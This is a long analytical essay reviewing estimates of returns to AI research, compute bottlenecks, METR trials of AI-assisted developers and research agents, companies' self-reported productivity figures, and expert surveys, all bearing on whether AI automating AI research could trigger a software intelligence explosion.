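Both numbers are hard to get. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) studies the chess program Stockfish, which developers updated frequently between 2013 and 2024. It measures efficiency by how much less computation a new version needs to play as well as an old one. Efficiency jumped sharply in 2020, when the developers introduced neural networks. A forecaster who treats the jump as a normal product of research will get a higher r than one who treats it as luck.

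Research input is even harder to measure. For chess, it could be the number of people working on the leading programs or the number working on any game-playing program worldwide. The smaller group usually grows faster in a new field because it starts from almost nothing, so using it gives a lower r. Neither count includes the computing power developers use for experiments. Erdil and colleagues report that often no available measure predicts progress significantly better than assuming that research effort has no effect. That assumption is surely false, so the data are too weak to tell a good measure from a bad one.

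Tadepalli has collected the published estimates of r for software and added his own. Two of the published estimates come from a 2025 Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Source | Software | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
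| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | None given | 1–4 |

Tadepalli constructed the range for chess himself from a standard error of 0.15. Only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models lies entirely above 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of Eth and Davidson's paper, concludes that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The table supports that possibility, but it would support the opposite conclusion almost as well.

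The choice of research input alone can produce most of this spread, so the same progress in software can imply a strong explosion or none. Tadepalli's central figure for efficiency growth is about 2.5x a year, and he lists several growth rates for research input. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3x a year since late 2022, which gives an r of about 1.1. Research and engineering staff across the sector have grown only about 23% a year, which gives 4.4. If experiments count as an input too, research input has grown about 3.2x a year, which gives 0.8.

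### Whether researchers can replace compute

The elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power determines how much a fixed stock of chips would hold back a growing number of AI researchers. Economists can infer it from how companies respond to prices. If computing power becomes 10% cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and companies then use about 20% more of it per researcher, the elasticity is about 2.

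In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made the first estimate for leading AI companies of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. When they count all of a company's research compute as the input, the elasticity is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which implies that the two are good substitutes. When they instead account for the compute that experiments at the scale of the largest models require, the estimate is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Because an elasticity can't be negative in theory, they treat this as zero, which implies that adding researchers wouldn't increase research output without more compute.

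The two measures give opposite answers because the largest models keep growing. Suppose a company acquires ten times as much research compute for the same number of researchers, while the compute needed to train the largest models also grows tenfold. By the first measure, each researcher has ten times as much compute, but by the second, each can still run only as many full-scale experiments as before. The first measure is more realistic if lessons from small experiments carry over to large models, and the second if they don't.

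How easily researchers can substitute for compute matters a lot for an intelligence explosion. Suppose the two matter equally at first, and a company then gets a hundred times as many researchers with no more compute. In the standard formula, an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 makes total research effort 35 times as large. With an elasticity of 0.61, which Epoch AI's GATE model uses for tasks in general, it becomes 2.7 times as large, and with an elasticity of zero it doesn't change.

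The standard errors do not include this uncertainty, because each applies only if the chosen measure of compute is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to construct their figures for wages and research compute from limited data. They plan randomised trials to estimate the elasticity more directly.

### Progress that depends on scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) provides some of the best evidence that small experiments can mislead. Hans Gundlach and his coauthors retrained older model designs with and without individual innovations, then extrapolated the results to the largest training runs. According to Tadepalli, they account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else a factor of only about 2.6.

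An innovation of this kind might save nothing in a small training run, half the compute in a run a hundred times larger, and three-quarters in one ten thousand times larger. Its measured value therefore depends on the size of the run. Gundlach and colleagues point out that this also makes good ideas harder to recognise, because an innovation that would greatly improve a large model may look unimpressive in a small test. A shortage of compute could therefore keep researchers from finding such an innovation as well as from using it.

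An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found almost no such effect. Ho and his coauthors fitted statistical models to 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, halved every 8.4 months. They also tested whether algorithms had changed how steeply performance improves with scale, and concluded that any such change contributed very little.

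Gundlach's result is more convincing on this point because his team changed one innovation at a time. In the historical data, the newest models were usually also the largest, so it is hard to separate the effect of better algorithms from an interaction between algorithms and scale. But his figures for the largest runs are extrapolations, which weakens his result.

The two studies imply very different values of r. If research input grows as fast as OpenAI's staff, Ho's rate gives an r of about 1.15, and the part of Gundlach's gain that doesn't depend on scale gives about 0.1. Cunningham and colleagues interpret Gundlach's results as progress of 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x at the largest scale, which would give an r of about 0.5 and 1.1 respectively. For a software intelligence explosion, which has to happen on fixed hardware, the low values may apply unless AI researchers can find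 algorithms that suit the hardware they have.

### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues approach the problem from the other side. They ask how much a more capable AI system would have to speed up research for progress to accelerate by itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. In their calibration, progress accelerates if

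r × (research effort added per ECI point) × (ECI points added by efficiency) > 1.

They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the main research inputs have each grown about threefold a year. The last factor, about 6.5, is the slope of models' ECI scores against the natural logarithm of training compute. They assume that better algorithms raise the score as much as an equal increase in compute, but Gundlach's results cast doubt on this.

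Cunningham and colleagues have almost no evidence for the middle factor, so they calculate how large it would have to be. They get 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional ECI point must add about 15% to research effort. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

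They then roughly estimate the actual productivity gain per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points averages about 9% a point, compounded. An average of 15% would have required a more than ninefold gain.

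The 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains, and faster engineering speeds up only part of research. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4x to 2x, which would come to only 2–4% a point. But Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point is probably rising, which an average can hide. If productivity rose 1.5-fold over the first eight points and 2.7-fold over the next eight, the total would still be fourfold, but the gain per point would have risen from 5% to 13%.

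The threshold is just as uncertain. The next table shows how it changes with the estimates of algorithmic progress they list, if research input still grows threefold a year and the 6.5 stays the same.

| Algorithmic progress a year | Implied r | Research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x (pretraining, small scale) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5x (pretraining, largest scale) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3x (their calibration) | 1.0 | 15% |
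| 3.5x (all stages of development) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10x (all stages of development) | 2.1 | 7% |

With progress of 10x a year, the threshold falls below 9%, and the conclusion reverses. But research input may also have grown faster than threefold, which would lower r and raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a METR research note, two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and write that they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

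Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate the missing factor. A more capable AI researcher is worth more than one copy of the old one. Older data on the trade-off between training a better model and running an existing one for longer suggest that an extra ECI point is worth roughly 16–35% more AI researchers. If running AI researchers accounts for a share S of all research spending, the point adds between 0.15 × S and 0.3 × S to research effort. For that increase to reach 0.15, S would have to be at least a half at the high end of the range and 1 at the low end.

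Nobody outside the companies knows S. A hundredfold rise could have taken the share of compute from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. If the share is now near 1%, this second method puts the current feedback far below the threshold.

### What AI companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list the data that would narrow these ranges most and that companies could share without revealing their methods. Outsiders have had little reliable information about training compute since 2024, so they can't separate progress in algorithms from growth in hardware. Companies could publish the compute used to train new models and measure algorithmic efficiency at several scales, which would also help resolve the conflict between Gundlach's and Ho's results.

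To measure research input, outsiders need to know how much companies spend on researchers, experiments and running AI for research, and how quickly each is growing. They currently have only some of this information. One estimate is that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. Staff figures usually combine researchers with other employees. Cunningham and colleagues ask for headcounts that separate researchers from engineers and junior staff from senior staff. They also ask for total research spending, with a price index, because the price of compute falls while wages don't.

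The most valuable data would come from experiments inside the companies. A company could randomly give some teams more researchers and others more compute, and compare their progress. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be guesses, but still informative. If managers expected no benefit from doubling either input alone but a large benefit from doubling both, that would support Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate.

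Companies could also report what share of technical advances comes from AI. This would be closer to the missing factor than how much code AI writes, since a laboratory can produce much more code without discovering much more.

### How many years fit into one

Davidson and Houlden assume that AI has fully automated AI research, then simulate what happens next. They use a *Monte Carlo simulation*, which draws each uncertain parameter at random from a range, runs the model, and repeats this many times.

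They estimate a probability of about 60% that software progress would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. These are years of total progress at recent rates, from both hardware and algorithms, so software has to make up for the contribution of hardware too.

If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, together they contribute a factor of 13.5 a year. To match three years of this combined progress, software would have to become about 2,500 times as efficient, and to match ten years, about 200 billion times. The table shows how much automation would initially have to speed up software progress. Its figures are illustrative and use the earlier growth formula, with β at 0.5 and no limit on efficiency.

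| Returns to research | To fit 3 years into one | To fit 10 years into one |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.8 | 11x | 114x |
| r = 1.0 | 7x | 24x |
| r = 1.2 | 5x | 8x |

Three years of progress could fit into one even if r is below 1 and the feedback is fading, as long as automation gives a large enough initial boost. The value of r matters much more for fitting ten years of progress into one. This is one reason an estimate of the chance that r exceeds 1 doesn't directly give the chance of a year of dramatically faster progress.

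The longer compression also requires software to have enormous room for improvement. If today's software were within a factor of a billion of its limits, a gain of 200 billion would be impossible whatever the value of r. In a comment on the paper, one author explains that he estimated the distance to those limits by asking people how efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain and how large they guessed the gains would be. Reviewers then checked the results. The 20% figure therefore depends heavily on informal guesses. The 60% figure is more robust to errors in those guesses because it requires far less room for improvement.

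Both probabilities also leave out the uncertainty about whether and when AI will automate AI research. A forecaster who sees a 50% chance of such automation by some date should give only about a 30% chance to a three-year compression that starts by then.

### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress that most estimates of r combine. In his model, *capability* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of inference compute, the computing power used to run trained models. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

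Improving AI's efficiency alone does not produce an intelligence explosion, because the tasks left to people limit the overall pace of research. Improving its capability alone is not enough either. AI may learn every task in the laboratory, but with a fixed supply of chips, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks, and there are no additional AI researchers to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

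Each condition takes the form of a return that has to exceed 1. For efficiency, it is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. For capability, it is

k × s × h / [(1 − σ) × growth rate of research input].

Here h is the growth rate of METR's time horizon, and s is the share of that growth due to better software rather than more training compute. The constant k converts longer time horizons into automated tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks.

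Tadepalli calculates the return for efficiency from four estimates of how fast efficiency grows. He gives half the weight to the falling cost of running models that reach a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions, adjusted for cheaper hardware, which implies growth of 3.2x a year. He splits the other half equally among Ho's pretraining estimate, an estimate for computer vision, and the small part of Gundlach's gain that doesn't depend on scale. The weighted average growth rate is 0.92 in natural logarithms, or 2.5x a year. Research input, based on staff numbers at leading AI companies, grows at 0.86 on the same scale, so the return is 0.92/0.86 = 1.07.

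The return for capability is much higher. METR's time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. He estimates k from how long skilled people take to complete METR's test tasks and gets 1.31, which implies that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do. When σ is 0.61, the return is 3.45.

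| | Baseline | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return for efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Return for capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

The intervals and shares come from a simulation with 200,000 draws. Tadepalli counts a draw as an explosion if both conditions hold, which happens in 49% of draws. In 37% only capability improves fast enough, in 7% only efficiency does, and in 7% neither does. Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of draws, so he considers it the likely bottleneck.

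The evidence for the high return for capability is weak. Tadepalli fits k to only the 15 tasks in his sample that take people longer than four hours. When he includes every task longer than one hour, k falls to 0.52, which would cut the return from 3.45 to about 1.4. If research tasks also couldn't replace one another at all, the return would be about 0.5, and capability would become the bottleneck. METR's test tasks are also tidier than real research, with automatic scoring and a clearly defined goal, so AI may be automating research more slowly than the time horizon suggests.

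The rate of efficiency progress accounts for most of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the variance, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. The rest comes from interactions between efficiency progress and the other inputs. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulation draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. A good measurement of efficiency progress would therefore help a forecaster more than better measurements of the other five inputs combined.

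Tadepalli warns that the 49% is a share of draws, not the probability of an explosion. He chose the distributions to span the published evidence, and other choices that seem equally reasonable would give a different share. If he had given his four efficiency estimates equal weight, only about 43% of draws would meet the efficiency condition, instead of 56%. If he had used only the estimate from the cost of running models, which he considers the closest to what the theory requires, about three-quarters would meet it. The data also cover different periods. The staff figures begin in late 2022, three of the efficiency estimates cover roughly a decade from 2012, and the fourth covers only April 2024 to November 2025.

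An "explosion" in this simulation can also be very slow, because the simulation counts any draw in which both returns exceed 1. With β at 0.5 and initial growth of 3x a year, the simple growth formula reaches infinity in 26 years if r is 1.07 and in nine years if r is 1.2. The published interval suggests that the lower of the two returns exceeds 1.2 in only about a third of draws. That third matters more than the full 49% for valuing AI over the next decade.

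The model also omits things that could change the result in either direction. It doesn't include compute for experiments, so the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu found in one of their specifications can't occur. People in the model always keep some research tasks, which rules out the full automation that Davidson and Houlden start from. If an AI has much better judgement than any human researcher about which ideas to pursue, it counts only as a more efficient worker on that task, although some forecasters expect this ability to drive an explosion.

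## Experiments and observations of AI doing AI research

Every model of the feedback loop requires an estimate of how much AI speeds up research. The cleanest way to get one is to allow AI on randomly chosen tasks and compare how long tasks take with and without that permission. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this kind, run at METR with 16 software developers. The developers did ordinary programming, which is also a large part of AI research.

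The developers had an average of five years' experience with the large open-source projects they worked on. They supplied 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, which took about two hours on average. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Earlier field trials had counted lines of code or finished changes, which AI can increase by writing longer code or splitting up the work. Here the developers defined each task before the coin flip, so AI couldn't improve the result in that way.

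Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Before the trial, they had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted that AI would cut it by almost 40%.

The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the true effect may have been small. The trial is good evidence against a large speed-up in that setting, but the setting was hard for AI. The developers knew their code very well, the projects had strict quality standards, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The AI systems also date from the first half of 2025. The gap between felt and measured effects matters more today, because much of the later evidence is people's own estimates.

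METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) reports that AI cut task times by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown.

METR considers these results unreliable because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. More of them refused to take part, since they would have had to do half their work without it. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Suppose a developer has ten 20-hour tasks, and AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. AI saves 22% across all ten, but if the developer holds back the two with the largest savings, the trial measures only 5%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are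 probably a lower bound on the time AI saves.

Surveys avoid this problem but rely on people's impressions. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, about the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. Speed overstates value when people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive data dashboard in an hour instead of three days, even though the project hardly needed one.

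Even the value estimates may be too high. Respondents put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3x, around the time the first trial measured a slowdown. The respondents and the trial's participants were different people doing different work, so both results could be right. But METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could find public work by two of them, and is confident that both overstated their gains.

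### Research without a fixed target

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents, which plan and carry out long series of actions by themselves, could complete a whole research project rather than just make a programmer faster. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other about detecting when a model that analyses tables receives data unlike what it was built for.

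An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model usage, internet access and time on specialised chips for each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work. They had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge the work much better than an ordinary conference reviewer with a few hours.

The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a six-point scale. The engineering was fine, and the agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical fault without help. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

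The agents failed mainly because of poor judgement. They began with ideas much like those of the original authors, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them after a poor result. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected their drafts and identified many of the flaws that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to the text instead of changing the research.

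Two papers are a tiny sample. Agents that could write an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. But the scores were far below the standard for an acceptable paper, and the team saw similar failures when it repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software. I would be surprised if bias explained much of the result.

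Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge a more important gap in the evidence. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of AI development depends on open-ended research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, argues that it does so only occasionally. New ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. If that is right, agents could greatly speed up AI development even if they still fail to write a good paper.

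Agents' judgement might also improve quickly. If AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, companies could use their verdicts to train agents. Kirgis and colleagues can't say whether the reviewers can do this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have judged them correctly.

### What money spent on agents buys

Agents do better when the goal is a number a computer can check, but their gains may run out quickly. METR (2026) studied this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight chips. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

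METR defines an agent's *expenditure horizon* as the budget at which the agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI's estimates of the work behind each record to calculate that people need about 16 hours to cut the training time by 1%. At $150 an hour, this costs roughly $2,500.

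It then let agents based on six models try to beat a record from March 2026, spending up to $10,000 on each attempt. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had a horizon of zero, because their apparent gains were only noise in the timing. The table shows the results for the two strongest models.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed improvement | about 1.5% | about 1% |
| Share of the improvement worth keeping | about 60% | about 50% |
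| Horizon if people need $1,000 per 1% | $120 | $160 |
| Horizon if people need $2,500 per 1% | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| Horizon if people need $10,000 per 1% | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The horizon depends heavily on the cost of human work, which is hard to estimate. But even $3,300 is a small fraction of the roughly $250,000 of labour that people have put into the contest. At METR's central estimate, $10,000 of human work would have bought an improvement of about 4%, compared with 1.5% from the better agent.

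Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most attempts, partly because METR gave the agents constant access to 32 chips. The two contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing power for all their records. A more economical set-up would reduce the agents' costs, but METR doubts that it would let them find larger improvements. The contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", though he praised a few, including GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data.

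METR compares the agents to apple pickers who can reach only the low branches. They pick those apples cheaply, but sending them back to the same tree yields very little. Cunningham (2026) argues more generally in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. This supports Tadepalli's objection to models in which only the number of AI researchers matters, since running more copies of an agent would finish the tasks it can do sooner but wouldn't enable it to do harder ones.

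Newer agents may do better. The Decoder points out that the test left out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, and the models METR tested had already gone from making no progress to making some.

The contest also gives some evidence for acceleration. The human work that went into each 1% improvement stayed about the same as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In Jones's law, this would put β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, close to zero. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range, and the estimates of effort are rough.

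### The companies' own figures

Anthropic has published much larger numbers about its own work, including those in the table. It also sells the product they describe.

| Figure | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% of code | Share of lines added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026 that it attributes to Claude | Says nothing about what the code is worth |
| 8x as much code | Lines added per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2024 | Counts quantity and not quality |
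| 4x as much output | Median estimate from 130 research staff in March 2026, compared with having no AI | People tend to overestimate their gains |
| 52x faster training code | Average speed-up that Claude Mythos Preview achieved on code for training a small model, April 2026 | Depends on how inefficient the original code was |

Anthropic acknowledges most of these weaknesses. It calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain and expects the true gain in output to be somewhat below fourfold.

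The 52x figure is useful mainly for comparing models on the same test. Claude Opus 4 managed about 3x in May 2025, and a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. The figure doesn't mean that AI research as a whole is fifty times faster. When agents did similar work on NanoGPT code that people had already spent two years improving, they gained about 1%. The models and tests differ, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but most of the difference probably comes from how much easy improvement was left.

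Anthropic also reports an experiment in which agents looked for ways to let a weaker AI model supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

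Evidence on judgement is more mixed. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked Claude what it would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the work turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for a model from five months earlier. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time.

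OpenAI has made similar claims. According to Kirgis and colleagues, it said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. They note that the 81-page document OpenAI published on the model's capabilities and safety doesn't mention this.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports a much more modest figure, the closest to what a forecaster needs. In a risk report published in August, Anthropic wrote that AI makes its research significantly faster, but that it does not yet believe the work is going twice as fast as it would without AI. This is also a self-assessment. A firm with a product to sell has little reason to understate the gain, although one under pressure over safety might.

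### Why more code can mean little more progress

Output can rise fourfold while research speeds up less than twofold. This happens, for example, if AI quadruples the speed of work that had taken less than two-thirds of the total time and leaves the rest unchanged.

Suppose a research project takes 20 weeks. Writing code takes eight, checking it takes two, and designing experiments and waiting for their results takes ten. If AI makes writing code eight times as fast, that step takes one week. The project now takes 13 weeks, so the laboratory works about 1.5 times as fast.

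When code is easier to write, people also tend to write more of it. If the team writes twice as much code for the same project, writing takes two weeks and checking takes four, and the whole project takes 16 weeks. The laboratory now produces 2.5 times as much code each week but finishes projects only 25% faster. Some of the extra projects will also pursue the same ideas, so if λ is 0.6, as in the earlier examples, 25% more research effort raises the speed of discovery by only about 14%.

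Part of this problem has already appeared at Anthropic, where human review of code has become a bottleneck. AI can take over some of the checking, but the ten weeks of experiments would still limit the gain to twofold.

### Telling a fading loop from an accelerating one

Most of the published figures would look the same whether AI progress was about to accelerate or slow down. Claude's share of the code, for example, can't exceed 100% and could reach that level in either case. A doubling of the pace of research wouldn't distinguish the two cases either, since a single large boost or extra chips and staff could produce it.

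METR identifies the effect of better AI on the speed of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain part of the loop. The most informative observation would be how that effect changes from one model to the next. A company could give its newest model to randomly chosen research teams and the previous model to the rest, while keeping staff and computing power equal. It could then compare how much each group improved the efficiency of AI, and repeat the experiment with every new model. Researchers in METR's second trial objected to working without AI, but they would probably object less to using the previous model.

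Suppose each new model is one point better on Epoch's capabilities index. If teams with the newer model make progress 6% faster the first time, then 9%, then 13%, the feedback loop is getting stronger and approaching the threshold of about 15% that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. If the gains are 6%, 4% and 3%, the loop is weakening, even though research gets faster each time. Teams in one company share ideas, which would make the measured gains too small. The company would also need to separately count improvements that need few resources to test, because rising gains in those alone could be temporary.

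## Expert surveys and published forecasts

Until companies run experiments like that, anyone who wants a probability for an intelligence explosion has to rely partly on other people's judgement. Few researchers have asked about an explosion directly, and most ask about related outcomes instead, such as very fast economic growth or a threefold speed-up in AI progress.

### Growth if AI progress is rapid

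The most detailed survey on growth is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which Ezra Karger and his coauthors ran between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample has 69 economists, 52 "AI experts" from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly in a tournament that an American intelligence agency organised. The survey took eight hours on average to complete.

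Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030. In the slow one, it can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and AI researchers do years of work in months or days. Economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13%, and the public gave it 18%.

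The table shows forecasts of annual growth in 2045–2049. Karger and his coauthors calculated the last column by fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves.

| | Median forecast | Median if AI progress is rapid | 10th to 90th percentile if rapid | Chance of growth above 10% if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% | 5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% | 10% |
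| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% | 6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% | 7% |

Even if AI outperforms people at most work by 2030, the median economist expects slower growth than in the 1950s and 1960s. The economists most often attributed this to slow adoption. They expect AI to take decades to raise productivity, as electricity and personal computers did. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

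Without the assumption of rapid progress, the chance of growth above 10% is 0.9% for economists, 1.4% for AI experts and 0.4% for superforecasters. These figures are probably the least reliable in the survey, because respondents gave only their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and the curves fitted to those answers were normal distributions, which have thin tails. For the rapid scenario, a normal curve through the median economist's answers gives only about a 0.3% chance of growth above 10%, so most of the 5% in the table must come from a minority of economists with much higher forecasts.

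The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped to run this survey, also questions the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of AI scientists, economists, industry and policy specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the panel's forecasts from June and July 2026. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. Both figures are close to what the AI experts in the earlier survey expected for the United States.

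Panellists also forecast AI's value to its users, which GDP largely misses. They think American chatbot users would on average want about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026, and $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. A minority of heavy users accounts for much of this average.

### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about growth

Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve and much less about the economics. Karger and his coauthors tested this by splitting the variance of the economists' growth forecasts for 2045–2049 into four parts.

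| | Each forecaster's own uncertainty | Disagreement between forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Growth within a given AI scenario | 75.3% | 19.4% |
| Which AI scenario occurs | 5.0% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from individual economists' own stated uncertainty. Nearly all of the disagreement between them is about how much a given level of AI would raise growth, which contradicts Cunningham.

The result is less decisive than it looks. The scenarios describe AI only in 2030, so if two economists disagree about how much AI will improve between 2030 and 2050, the calculation counts this as a disagreement about economics. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so one respondent might imagine AI that barely meets the description while another might imagine superintelligence a few years later.

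Karger and his coauthors also capped growth at 10% so that a few extreme forecasts wouldn't dominate the variance. This is reasonable for studying ordinary disagreement, but it removes most of an explosion's effect on the variance. Suppose an economist expects growth of 2.5% but gives a 1% chance to growth of 30%. That chance adds about 7.5 to the variance, measured in squared percentage points, which is more than the variance of all the economists' forecasts together (4.7). With the cap, it adds less than 0.6.

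A small pilot by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute also found more disagreement about AI's effects than about its progress. Eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the probability that "effective compute" would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%.

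The gap almost disappeared when both groups assumed that AI would beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. But the groups still disagreed widely about the consequences. The experts' medians were above 18% for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Even assuming a tenfold acceleration didn't close this gap. According to METR, the experts generally thought a threefold acceleration implied artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The superforecasters were split on whether it did.

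With so few participants, replacing one or two people could have changed these medians a lot. A threefold acceleration could also come from a single large boost or from extra chips rather than an intelligence explosion, although both groups thought a big acceleration in computing power was unlikely.

### Scenarios without probabilities

Official forecasters usually publish one central projection. Karger and his coauthors compared nine official and private forecasts of American growth for 2025–2029. Eight were between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the ninth was 2.8%. Readers can't tell from these central figures how likely a much larger change is.

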